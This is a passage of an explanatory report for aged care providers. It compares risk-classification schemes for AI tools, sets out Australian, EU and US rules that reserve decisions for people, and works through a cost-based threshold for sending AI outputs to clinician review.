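*Reach* is how many people one fault affects. A nurse who misreads a chart puts one resident at risk, while a wrong setting in a deterioration model affects all 120 residents of a home on the same morning. If the provider runs 30 homes, the fault may affect all of them.

These criteria overlap, so adding eight separate scores would count some risks twice. For example, frailty makes a given error more severe, and poor visibility makes harm more likely. Most schemes use only two dimensions, so raters must remember to fit the other criteria into them.

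### How device regulators classify software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a framework for medical software. Its matrix categorises software by how serious the person's condition is and how much weight the software's information carries in the clinical decision, with Category IV the highest. The matrix also appears in the FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*.

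| Condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives clinical management | Informs clinical management |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

In the IMDRF's terms, software "drives" clinical management when it guides the next step, for instance by sorting patients or picking up early signs of illness. It "informs" clinical management when nobody needs to act on the information soon, which is a narrower meaning than "informs" has in the description of the invented home's tools. The home's deterioration score leaves the choice to the nurse, but she uses it to decide whom to see first, so it probably drives clinical management.

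The matrix doesn't include likelihood, so a tool with ten years of good results gets the same category as one that nobody has tested. This makes sense for a regulator classifying new products but is less useful to a provider that has its own records.

IMDRF (2025) added a longer document on describing medical software and its risks. According to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory staff, it supplements rather than replaces the 2014 framework. IMDRF also advises revisiting the risks when the software changes and warns against using the document's list of considerations as a checklist.

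#### The Australian classes

Australia's classes for medical software use similar ideas. RAPath's unofficial guide, *Software & AI*, summarises them by the harm an incorrect output could do. Software goes in Class III if the output could lead to death or severe deterioration, Class IIb if the condition is serious, and Class IIa if it isn't. The class drops by one level if the software only makes a recommendation to a health professional and doesn't replace clinical judgement. RegDesk, a regulatory information firm, describes the same distinction between software that specifies a treatment itself and software that recommends one to a professional.

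If a wrong antipsychotic dose could kill a frail resident, software that orders the dose would be in Class III, and software that suggests it to the nurse and doctor would be in Class IIb. The lower classification is based on the assumption that the professional actually decides. If the nurse accepts every prompt, the product stays in Class IIb, but the home is using it much like a Class III product.

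Some software has no class. TGA's *Regulatory changes for software based medical devices* (2024) covers excluded and exempt products, and the antipsychotic prompt might be exempt as decision support, depending on its design.

Software with predictive or prognostic functions currently counts as low-risk. The TGA's 2025 review found no need to change the classes for now, but left open a later look at this software (Chambers' *Ensuring healthy levels of AI regulation*). Such software can still be a medical device. The law firm Mallesons reported that TGA guidance from February 2026 covers cloud-based analytics that predict patient outcomes (Mallesons' *New TGA guidance on the regulation of AI-based software medical devices* (2026)). TGA's *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026), a set of July slides, lists identifying patients at risk of sepsis or readmission as an example of how health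 care uses AI. The home's deterioration score therefore probably falls in Class I, the lowest class. In February 2026, Pulse+IT reported that an AI product from the health software firm Alcidion, Miya Precision Concept Detection, had been listed on the Australian register in that class.

### The NHS matrix

England has two clinical safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to developers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use the software, including social care providers, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The current versions date from 2018. A consultation on improving both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, so providers should expect changes.

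Under these standards, organisations rate hazards, which are the particular ways software could cause harm. One tool can have many ratings because leaving a fall out of a summary and putting the summary under the wrong resident's name, for example, are separate hazards. The example matrix in the guidance has five levels of severity, from minor to catastrophic, and five levels of likelihood, from very low to very high. Severity depends on how many people are harmed as well as how badly, so one death is major and several deaths are catastrophic.

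Each combination gives a rating from 1 to 5, which determines whether the risk is acceptable:

- 1: The risk is acceptable without further action.
- 2: The risk is acceptable if reducing it further would cost more than the benefit.
- 3: The risk is undesirable, and acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical.
- 4: The organisation must remove the risk or reduce it to an acceptable level.
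- 5: The risk is unacceptable.

The most useful part for a provider is that each rating is linked to an action. Unlike a red square on a chart, a rating of 4 means that a manager has to change something. She can rate the hazard again after adding a safeguard, such as a rule that the night nurse checks the incident log as well as the summary.

### The EU's categories

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk by listed category rather than by score. A system can fall into a listed category in two ways.

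The first is through product law, under which AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. This applies to most medical device software. According to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission's guidance also counts realistic ways a product could fail, not just its stated purpose.

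A system can also be high risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Under essential services, the list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who can receive public benefits and services, including health care. It also includes systems that set life and health insurance prices and systems that triage emergency patients. Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool would probably be classed as high risk if it were used in Europe, because it helps decide how much publicly funded care a person gets. Some Annex III systems can be exempt from the high-risk category if they do only a narrow or preparatory task and don't profile people.

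An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. From those dates, high-risk systems will be subject to duties that include human oversight. For an Australian aged care home, these high-risk categories are only a point of comparison.

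### Australian government guidance

The National AI Centre gives organisations a list of questions and treats each "yes" as a sign of higher risk. For example, the questions ask whether a system has a legal or significant effect on a person, works without meaningful oversight, or uses data that fails to represent the people it affects. The answers aren't combined into a total score, so each organisation has to decide how many "yes" answers are too many. The Centre also considers general-purpose AI potentially riskier than a narrow tool for the same task. On that view, a general-purpose chatbot that writes care notes could be riskier than a purpose-built note tool, even if both write equally well.

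The DTA wrote a more formal method for federal agencies, which must have the assessments in place by 15 December 2026 and deal with existing uses by 30 April 2027 (DTA's *AI use case impact assessment*). Aged care providers have no such duty, but they can still use the method.

An agency first checks whether the use is in scope. One criterion is that the AI is designed to use personal or sensitive data, which would cover nearly every clinical tool in a care home. The DTA says health uses are not automatically high-risk. The agency then rates eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, harm to people and loss of privacy, by likelihood and consequence. The ratings measure inherent risk, the risk with ordinary safeguards in place but before any new ones are added.

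DTA's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, from an earlier version of the policy, contains a matrix that gives these ratings:

| Consequence | Low rating if the harm is | Medium rating if the harm is | High rating if the harm is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insignificant | Rare, unlikely or possible | Likely or almost certain | Never |
| Minor | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain | Never |
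| Moderate | Rare | Unlikely, possible or likely | Almost certain |
| Major | Never | Rare or unlikely | Possible, likely or almost certain |
| Severe | Never | Rare | Unlikely or anything more probable |

DTA's *Inherent risk assessment* uses the highest of its eight ratings as the overall rating. If assessors are unsure or disagree, they choose the higher rating. An agency may stop early if every rating is low. A medium or high rating requires a full assessment, and a high one also requires a review at least every 12 months.

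A provider would have to rewrite the DTA's descriptions of consequences because the examples are scaled to a whole country. They define "severe" harm to people as profound harm to "broad segments of the public". If a provider applied that definition literally, no error in a home with 120 residents could be severe, even if it killed someone.

### Scoring the four decisions

The table below uses the invented home's own version of the DTA's scale, in which "major" means lasting harm to a resident and "severe" means a death. The last column rates only the risk of harm to people. The IMDRF column treats the residents' conditions as critical because the 2014 framework lists a fragile population as one sign of a critical condition. All the ratings are judgements, and another assessor could reasonably place some of them a step higher or lower.

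| Decision | IMDRF category | Australian device class | EU AI Act | Government matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Daily summary | None | None, if it only summarises | Not high-risk | Medium (unlikely, major) |
| 2. Deterioration score | III | Probably Class I | Probably high-risk, as a medical device | High (possible, severe) |
| 3. Antipsychotic suggestion | III | Class IIb, unless exempt | Probably high-risk, as a medical device | High (possible, severe) |
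| 4. Night roster | None | None | High-risk only if it assigns work by workers' behaviour or personal traits | High (possible, major) |

The schemes differ least on the antipsychotic suggestion, a clinical recommendation about a dangerous medicine for a vulnerable person. Device regulators had this sort of case in mind.

The frameworks differ most on the roster. Device rules apply only to software with a medical purpose, and a roster has none, even if it leaves residents waiting longer for help at night. The EU could classify it as high-risk, but under the employment category, which is meant to protect the care workers. A roster that cut the night shift from five workers to four without considering their personal traits would not fall into that category. The DTA's matrix rates the roster as high risk because the rating is based on what could happen to people, whatever the software is for.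 The rater still has to identify the hazard first, and someone who sees the roster as an office tool might not consider that residents could fall.

The summary has no device class for a similar reason. Like a scribe, it could become a medical device if it began to suggest diagnoses or treatments, as GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care* (2025) explains, but leaving out a fall wouldn't change its status. According to the TGA, many AI products in health care, including digital scribes, have not been assessed for quality, safety or performance before use because they don't meet the definition of a medical device. A provider therefore can't infer from the lack of a class whether the summaries are accurate.

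The deterioration score is in the second-highest IMDRF category and is probably high-risk in Europe, but it is probably in the lowest Australian class. The Australian class seems to be low because the rules name functions such as diagnosis and treatment, whereas the score predicts that someone may become ill. That distinction probably matters little to a nurse who uses the score to decide whom to see first.

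Rating specific hazards by severity and likelihood is the best starting point for a provider, because no other approach here can rate all four decisions. The device class is still worth recording, since a high class is a good reason to be careful. However, a low class, or no class, isn't evidence of safety.

### Can a matrix be trusted?

Many risk registers multiply a severity score by a likelihood score. This is a problem because the scores are ordinal, which means they show order but not distance. A severity of 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

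Suppose the home scores a late supper tray as severity 2 and likelihood 5, and a missed infection as severity 4 and likelihood 2. Multiplying severity by likelihood gives 10 for the tray and 8 for the infection, so the tray looks like the bigger problem. Now suppose the home relabels the same five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which keeps them in the same order. The tray still scores 10, but the infection now scores 16, so the ranking reverses even though nothing in the home has changed.

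Looking up the rating in a table avoids some of the problems with multiplying likelihood by severity. In the DTA's matrix, an unlikely but severe harm is high and an almost certain but minor one is medium, although multiplication would give both a score of 10. But a rare severe harm and an almost certain insignificant one are both medium, so a remote chance of death gets the same rating as a daily nuisance. The bands are also wide. For example, a possible major harm and an almost certain severe harm are both high, even though the second is far worse.

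A provider can deal with most of these problems by using the matrix only to sort hazards into a few groups, each with its own action, and never adding or averaging the ratings. It can set a minimum rating for any hazard that could kill someone. Where it has records, it should also record the actual frequency, because "three missed deteriorations last year" is harder to misread than "possible".

Better forms can help different assessors reach the same risk rating. New South Wales released a spreadsheet for this purpose, designed with CSIRO's Data61, a national research group (iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*). But consistent ratings can still be wrong, and a provider can find out only by comparing them with what happened later.

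### Product classes and local use

A device's class depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so it can't reflect how a particular aged care home uses the product. Suppose a vendor tested a deterioration model in hospital wards where nurses recorded vital signs every four hours. A home that records them weekly could buy the same model, with the same class, and miss far more illness. The TGA reported that users often apply AI products beyond their original scope, where nobody has validated their performance.

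This is a good argument against relying on the class alone, but the class is still useful. It helps determine how much evidence a manufacturer needs before selling the product, and a small home couldn't produce that evidence itself. The English standards sensibly divide the work by requiring both developers and adopters to assess the risk, as NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* describes.

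A provider can assess the likelihood of harm from an AI tool without doing much of the work itself. It can ask the vendor what kinds of residents and records the tool was tested on, compare these with its own, and rate harm as more likely if they differ a lot. It should also repeat the rating when staff change how they use the tool, for example when they start to drop residents with low scores from the doctor's list.

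### When everything is high risk

Three of the invented home's four decisions rated high under the government matrix. The fourth, the summary, would too if an assessor changed "unlikely" to "possible", and the DTA's rule for doubtful cases encourages that change. The matrix is even less able to separate decisions in aged care, because the worst realistic result of almost any error for a very frail person is death. If every tool gets the top severity rating, severity can't help distinguish them.

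Escalating too many decisions can cause harm. If an aged care nurse had to review 120 deterioration scores every morning, at five minutes each, the work would take ten hours. She would have to rush the reviews or neglect residents, and either would probably do more harm than the errors she was looking for.

Providers should rate the tool and the individual decision separately. The deterioration model can be a high-risk tool that needs regular accuracy checks, even though most of its daily scores need no further review. Providers should also compare the tool with what the home would do without it. The DTA asks agencies to outline alternatives that don't use AI. If nurses would otherwise visit residents in room order, even an imperfect score may well lower the overall risk.

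Governments also offer faster assessments for low-risk uses. The NSW Office for AI claimed that its spreadsheet cuts an assessment from days to less than 30 minutes and that low-risk systems move through quickly, according to iTnews. The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment-LITE* offers a shorter assessment for limited and tested uses, including trials. An aged care home could use a similar assessment for a tool that designs the activities calendar.

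Before adopting a definition, a provider can apply it to last month's decisions and count how many would need review. If there are too many for staff to review properly, either the definition is too broad or the provider is using more high-risk software than it can supervise. In the second case, the provider should restrict the software rather than change the definition. DTA's *Threshold assessment outcome* allows an agency to narrow a tool's scope or function until its risk is low. Similarly, an aged care home could let its rostering software suggest who works each night but not how many. That would remove most of the danger to residents and cost less than reviewing every roster the software produces.

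## Decisions that the law keeps for a person

A person must make some AI-supported decisions because a law or professional rule names who must make them. These requirements are categorical triggers, which apply whatever rating the provider gives the decision. In Australian aged care, the clearest ones concern restrictive practices. The antipsychotic suggestion is the only one of the invented home's four tools that falls under them.

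### Restrictive practices in aged care

The Victorian Department of Health's *Restrictive practices and informed consent in aged care* lists five kinds of restrictive practice: chemical, physical, mechanical and environmental restraint, and seclusion. A provider may use one only as a last resort to prevent harm to the resident or someone else, and only after it has tried other strategies and documented them.

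The Aged Care Act 2024 and the Aged Care Rules 2025 add further conditions for restrictive practices. According to the Queensland University of Technology's *Restrictive Practices factsheet* (2025), the practice must follow the resident's behaviour support plan and state law, and must not be inconsistent with the Act's Statement of Rights. The provider must also monitor the practice and consider whether it can reduce or stop it. Following these rules is a condition of registration.

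Chemical restraint means giving a medicine mainly to influence someone's behaviour. Giving a medicine to treat a diagnosed mental disorder or a physical illness doesn't count, so the same tablet can be a restraint for one resident and a treatment for another. Software that suggests a dose because the word "agitated" appears in the notes hasn't established which of these the dose would be.

The rules divide the work among several people:

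- **Assessing and prescribing.** A doctor or nurse practitioner (a senior nurse who can prescribe) assesses the risk of harm, decides whether the medicine is necessary and prescribes it. The prescriber also obtains informed consent to the prescription, according to the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Restrictive practices in aged care*.
- **Consenting.** The resident consents to the ongoing use of the restraint. If he lacks the capacity, a "restrictive practices substitute decision-maker" does so for him. Primary Health Tasmania's *Aged care reform update* (2026) explains that the provider must record this consent, and also its consultation about how long and how often it will use the restraint and what it hopes to achieve.
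- **Reviewing.** The provider's staff monitor the effects and keep the prescriber informed about changes in the resident's needs or condition.

State law affects who can be the substitute decision-maker. Compass, a website about elder abuse, describes a Victorian Act that since 1 July 2025 has ranked the people who can decide for a resident. An aged care home therefore has to check that the person who usually signs a resident's forms, such as a daughter, is legally entitled to make the decision.

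In home care, the person's care and services plan must set out when, how and for how long a provider may use a restrictive practice, and when it must review that use, according to Inside Ageing's *What does the new Aged Care Act say about medically or physically*.

#### The suggested antipsychotic

At seven one evening, a resident with dementia starts to shout, and the invented home's software suggests another dose of his as-needed antipsychotic. His doctor prescribed it two months ago, with a daily maximum. The nurse on shift would have to do roughly this:

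1. She looks for a cause, such as pain, a full bladder, an infection or the television next door. If she suspects an infection, she calls the doctor about that. Otherwise she tries the other strategies in his behaviour support plan and records what happened.
2. She decides what the dose would be for. If its main purpose is to stop the shouting, it is chemical restraint, and the behaviour support plan has to cover it.
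3. She compares the suggestion with the prescription. If another dose would exceed the daily maximum, she needs a new order from a prescriber, because neither she nor the software can raise the limit.
4. She checks that the consent on file covers this use. If his wife agreed to one dose on bad evenings and the software suggests a second, the home needs to speak to her again. QUT's factsheet gives an emergency as the only exception to obtaining consent, and even an emergency doesn't turn a software prompt into a prescription.
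5. If she gives the dose, she watches for drowsiness and unsteadiness, records the effect and makes sure that the prescriber hears about it.

The software could speed up several of these steps, for example by showing which strategies calmed him last week or warning that the consent has expired. But the nurse still has the same five steps to complete whether the prompt has 60% or 99% confidence.

These steps would probably miss it if the software's prompts doubled the number of doses the home gives in a month, because every extra dose could still be within the prescription and the consent. Only a count across the whole home would show the increase, so it is a matter for tool escalation.

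### Clinicians remain responsible

Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, works with national boards for professions such as medicine and nursing. Ahpra's *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare* applies the boards' existing codes of conduct to AI. Under this guidance, practitioners remain responsible for safe care and must apply human judgement to AI output. *Ahpra introduces AI guidance for health practitioners*, a law firm's summary (Gordon, Burrett and Etchegaray, 2024), states that individual practitioners are responsible for "any and all AI" they use in practice.

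The Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia's *Applying your code of conduct to evolving technologies* (2024) tells nurses to consider accountability, transparency, informed consent and whether they have an appropriate understanding of the tool. So a nurse who gave the second dose couldn't defend herself just by showing that the software had recommended it.

Unlike the rules on restraint, these rules set out who is responsible for a decision but don't list the decisions that need review before they take effect. They also apply only to registered practitioners, and most care workers aren't registered. If a care worker reads in the daily summary that a resident can walk to the bathroom alone, and acts on it, no practitioner code requires a clinician to check the summary first. The home has to arrange that check itself, for example by having a nurse confirm any change in how much help a resident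 needs.

Nurses could fairly object that they have the responsibility but little power. The nurse probably didn't choose the tool, can't see how it weighs the notes and may be the only nurse on duty. But she is the one who can examine the man, so it would be odd to excuse her from judging whether he needs a sedative. The board's point about understanding the tool also gives her a good reason to refuse to rely on one that nobody has explained to her.

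### The Privacy Act's transparency duty

From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require many organisations to disclose in their privacy policies how software uses personal information in significant decisions. Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026), a law firm's note of 30 November, still gives that date. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, announced its resources on the duty on 30 September in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

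OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), which came out in May, sets out the legal test. The duty applies when all three of these are true:

1. A program makes the decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to it, and the organisation "arranged for" this.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests, for better or worse.
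3. The program uses personal information about that person.

A program meets the "substantially" requirement if it is a key factor in a human's decision. The issues paper's example is a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline so that staff can decide whose call to take first. A spreadsheet that only calculates a caller's age from her date of birth doesn't meet the requirement.

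#### Which providers and which tools

The duty covers private organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million, federal agencies, and some smaller businesses, including health service providers. That should include nearly all private hospitals and aged care homes. State-run public hospitals generally come under state privacy law.

A provider can't avoid the duty by buying the software from someone else. According to Piper Alderman's *When The Machine Decides* (2026), a law firm's account of the final guidance, an organisation can also "arrange for" a program by letting staff use a chatbot for a decision. The OAIC's example is about performance reviews, but a home that lets nurses ask a chatbot which residents need a doctor seems to be in the same position. The firm adds that an effect that would be trivial for most people may be significant for a vulnerable person, which is especially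 relevant in aged care.

The invented home's deterioration score closely resembles the hotline spreadsheet, so the home should probably disclose it. It should probably also disclose the antipsychotic prompt if nurses give its suggestions real weight. Whether it should disclose the daily summary is less clear, because the summary makes no recommendations. In doubtful cases, the OAIC advises being cautious and including the information.

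The roster shows a limit of the duty. It may use personal information about care workers, though Piper Alderman notes that the OAIC hasn't expressly addressed whether employee information is exempt. It probably uses no personal information about individual residents, and if so, the residents who wait longer at night get no information under the duty.

#### What the privacy policy must disclose

The policy must describe the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they play a substantial and direct part. A provider can leave out commercially confidential details but must include tools it bought years ago, because the duty applies to decisions made after the start date even if the provider collected the information earlier (Gilbert + Tobin, *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*). The OAIC's guidance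 isn't strictly binding, but breaching the duty itself may lead to civil penalties (Legal 500, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)*, 2026).

The home's policy could meet the duty with something like this: "We use software that reads your care notes and observations each morning and scores your risk of becoming unwell. Nurses use the score to help decide who to see first."

#### Disclosure without a right to review

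The duty does not give anyone a right to human review. The OAIC's issues paper states that the duty creates no right to contest a decision or request information, and no obligation to notify the person affected. A resident's son could read the home's policy, learn that a score put his mother last on the morning list, and still have no right under this provision to have a nurse review her place on it. He could use the home's complaints process, but the policy would only help him see that he has something to complain about.

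Since 1 July 2026, Western Australia's Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act has required the organisations it covers to notify people about significant automated decisions, explain how they use the automation if someone asks, and let people request human intervention. These duties probably apply to the state's public hospitals but not to a private aged care home without a government contract.

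People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026) asked the OAIC for criteria for when software must not decide at all. Its list includes complex cases, people who can't understand the explanation, and proposals to remove supports that are essential to someone's health. These would be categorical triggers for escalation to a person. Guidance on a disclosure duty probably couldn't make them binding, so they would need legislation, but a provider could adopt the list now as its own policy.

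### Europe

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to health data.

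Unlike the Australian duty, Article 22 can require an organisation to involve a person. It covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might try to avoid it by adding a human at the end. Under European regulators' guidelines, token involvement isn't enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An aged care home where everybody follows a deterioration score might face a similar argument, although the ruling concerned credit scores.

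The EU AI Act adds duties for organisations, such as hospitals, that use high-risk AI systems. The Act calls these organisations "deployers" and uses "provider" for the developer. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Developers must design the system so that those people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Most of these requirements are not yet in effect because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties.

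### The United States

People often confuse two kinds of American rules on human review. Some bind the clinicians and organisations that deliver care, and others bind insurers, which decide whether to pay for it.

A Texas law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review the records the AI creates to the state medical board's standards. Under a California law from January 2025, health facilities that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must either include a disclaimer or have a licensed professional read and review the message.

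Another California law, from January 2025, prohibits insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must decide, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. A federal rule has a similar effect on Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that many older Americans choose in place of standard Medicare. These plans must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, and a suitably qualified professional must review a denial. The federal agency that runs Medicare told plans in February 2024 that an algorithm may assist with this individual assessment but can't replace it.

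None of the insurer rules would bind an aged care home, but providers can still use them as models because, unlike most rules on human oversight, they specify what the reviewer has to look at.

#### The nH Predict lawsuit

In the best-known American case, families of two dead Medicare Advantage members allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used AI in place of medical professionals to wrongly deny care to elderly patients (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, *Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint*, 2023). The tool, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care someone will need after leaving hospital.

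InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* relayed a claim by the news site STAT that UnitedHealth managers set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length projected by software. For a 20-day projection, that is less than five hours, so if the claim is true, a clinician could meet the goal only by agreeing with the software almost to the day. The insurer has said it uses the tool only as a guide.

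The court hasn't decided who is right. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but let those about breach of contract and good faith continue, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move*. In March 2026 it ordered the insurer to hand over records on whether the tool was designed to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. The case was still open in September, when the insurer filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

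According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in*, the surviving legal claims against UnitedHealthcare rest partly on how the insurer described who decides insurance claims. They concern a promise rather than a special rule for AI, so an aged care home that tells families "a nurse makes every decision about your mother's care" should make sure that this is true.

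### A signature in three seconds

Suppose the invented home decides to be safe and has a nurse approve every output. She opens the deterioration scores at seven in the morning and approves all 120 in six minutes, or three seconds each. She treats summaries and antipsychotic prompts the same way. Now suppose each of the rules applied to outputs approved like this:

| Rule | Who has the duty | Does the quick signature satisfy it? |
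| --- | --- | --- |
| Restrictive practice rules (Australia) | Provider and prescriber | No. It is neither an assessment nor consent |
| Practitioner codes (Australia) | Registered clinician | No, if she applied no judgement. She remains responsible |
| Privacy Act duty (Australia) | Provider | The duty requires no signature, only disclosure |
| GDPR Article 22 | Organisation that decides | Probably not. The decision may still count as solely automated |
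| AI Act oversight duties | Organisation that uses the system | Probably not, if the workload leaves her no real chance to disagree |
| Texas record review | Practitioner | Only if she could read the record properly in that time |
| California patient messages | Provider | Only if she read the message. Otherwise it needs the disclaimer |
| California and Medicare Advantage rules on denials | Insurer | No, if nobody considered the patient's circumstances |

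Piper Alderman reports that, under the OAIC's guidance, having a person review the software's output doesn't by itself remove a decision from the Privacy Act duty to disclose the software's use in the privacy policy. The relevant factors include how much staff rely on the output and how likely they are to override it. If a nurse approves every output, that is evidence that the software is a key factor in the decision. Carroll & O'Dea report that AI outputs in significant decisions will generally be covered unless people have extensive oversight and control. Adding two sentences to the privacy policy would be much easier than proving that level of oversight and control.

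None of these rules sets a minimum review time, and adding one would be a mistake. A nurse who has known a resident for three years and saw her at breakfast can sensibly agree with a low score at a glance. A reviewer can also leave a screen open for five minutes while answering the phone. But time stamps are still evidence, and 120 approvals in six minutes would make it very hard to argue that the reviewer considered each resident.

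The home could drop the bulk approval altogether, because none of these Australian rules requires a clinician to sign every score or summary. Nurses remain responsible for how they use the scores and summaries. But for the antipsychotic prompt, the law requires specific people to do specific work. The home could replace that prompt's "approve" button with fields for the suspected cause, the strategies tried, the prescriber's order and the consent, which a nurse couldn't honestly fill in within three seconds.

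## When one decision should go to a clinician

The law specifies who must decide about a sedative, but it leaves most scores, summaries and suggestions to the provider's judgement. A provider can estimate which of these are worth a clinician's time, then check whether its clinicians have enough time to review them.

### Deriving a threshold

Every review costs staff time, and most reviews prevent nothing because the output was right. The calculation needs four estimates:

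- *p* is the chance that the output is wrong.
- *H* is the harm if staff act on a wrong output without review, which depends on severity, reversibility and the other criteria for high risk.
- *q* is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches.
- *C* is the cost of one review.

A review prevents harm only if the output is wrong and the reviewer notices, so its expected benefit is p × q × H. Review pays when

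p × q × H > C, or equivalently p > C / (qH).

The threshold is therefore C / (qH). *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes a similar idea used in selective prediction, where a system can reject a prediction but incurs a specified penalty for doing so.

C and H must be in the same units. Suppose the invented home measures both in minutes of nursing time. A review takes 10 minutes (C), and the home would give up 2,000 minutes, about 33 hours, to prevent the harm (H). If the reviewer catches half the errors, the threshold is 10 / (0.5 × 2,000), which is 1%. If she catches one in ten, it is 10 / (0.1 × 2,000), which is 5%.

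So an output with a 3% chance of being wrong should go to the first reviewer but not to the second. A worse reviewer should see fewer cases because her 10 minutes prevent less harm. A home with a q of 0.1 should probably try to improve its reviews before it debates the threshold. For trivial harms the threshold can exceed 100%, so review is never worthwhile.

p is the chance that the tool's output is wrong, not the tool's own risk score. A deterioration score of 85 doesn't mean that the output has an 85% chance of being wrong. If a low score indicates that a resident can wait for the routine round, p is the chance that the resident is in fact deteriorating.

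#### What the rule leaves out

A reviewer may also replace a correct output with a mistake, which the simple version ignores. If she does this to 1% of correct outputs, and each mistake does the same 2,000 minutes' worth of harm, the threshold rises from 1% to about 2.9%.

The rule also does not account for fairness. If the home uses one average value of p for everyone, it will underestimate the risk for residents who speak little English and have shorter notes. Estimating p separately for them helps, but the choice of H can be unfair too. A home that measured harm in years of life lost would give its oldest residents the smallest H and so the fewest reviews.

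Some harms shouldn't be weighed against staff time. For example, the legal conditions on sedating a resident to control his behaviour apply however much nursing time they take. Decisions covered by such conditions always go to a clinician, and the calculation of harm against staff time applies only to the rest.

### The limit set by staff time

Even a well-chosen threshold can produce more reviews than the staff can do. The number of reviews depends on the tool's *sensitivity* (the share of deteriorating residents it flags) and *specificity* (the share of other residents it does not flag).

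In this hypothetical example, a home has 120 residents, 1% of them start to deteriorate on a given day, and a nurse spends 10 minutes on each alert. The home can choose between two settings of the same tool.

| Each day | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| True alerts | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| False alerts | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| Nurse time | 128 minutes | 43 minutes |
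| Deteriorating residents missed | 0.24 | 0.48 |

On the sensitive setting, the nurse gets about one true alert and 12 false ones a day. There are so many false alerts because nearly 119 residents are not deteriorating, and at 90% specificity a tenth of them still set off an alert. The strict setting cuts her work by two-thirds but doubles missed cases from about seven a month to 14.

Providers can use the threshold to choose between the settings. The sensitive setting adds 8.6 alerts a day, of which 0.24, or 2.8%, are true. That is above the 1% threshold for a nurse who catches half of the cases she checks, so the extra alerts are worth her time. They aren't worth the time of a nurse who catches one in ten, because her threshold is 5%.

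But q probably falls when the number of alerts triples. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all when most alerts turn out to be false. If the nurse catches half of the true cases flagged on the strict setting, she finds 0.36 a day. To find as many on the sensitive setting, she would need to catch 37.5% of the true cases it flags. If fatigue causes her to catch a smaller share, she finds fewer sick residents than she would on the strict setting.

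A nurse with a spare hour each morning can review the alerts from the strict setting but not the sensitive one. If the home can't accept 14 missed cases a month, it needs more nursing time or a better tool, because moving the threshold only trades missed cases for extra alerts.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software that alerts staff to patients at risk. The best-studied example comes from Epic, an American maker of hospital record systems, which released its first sepsis model in 2018. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* summarises earlier research on admitted patients, which found that the model caught 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alerts were right.

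Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. It did better than the first version at every site. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, and the median warning time ranged from about two to ten hours.

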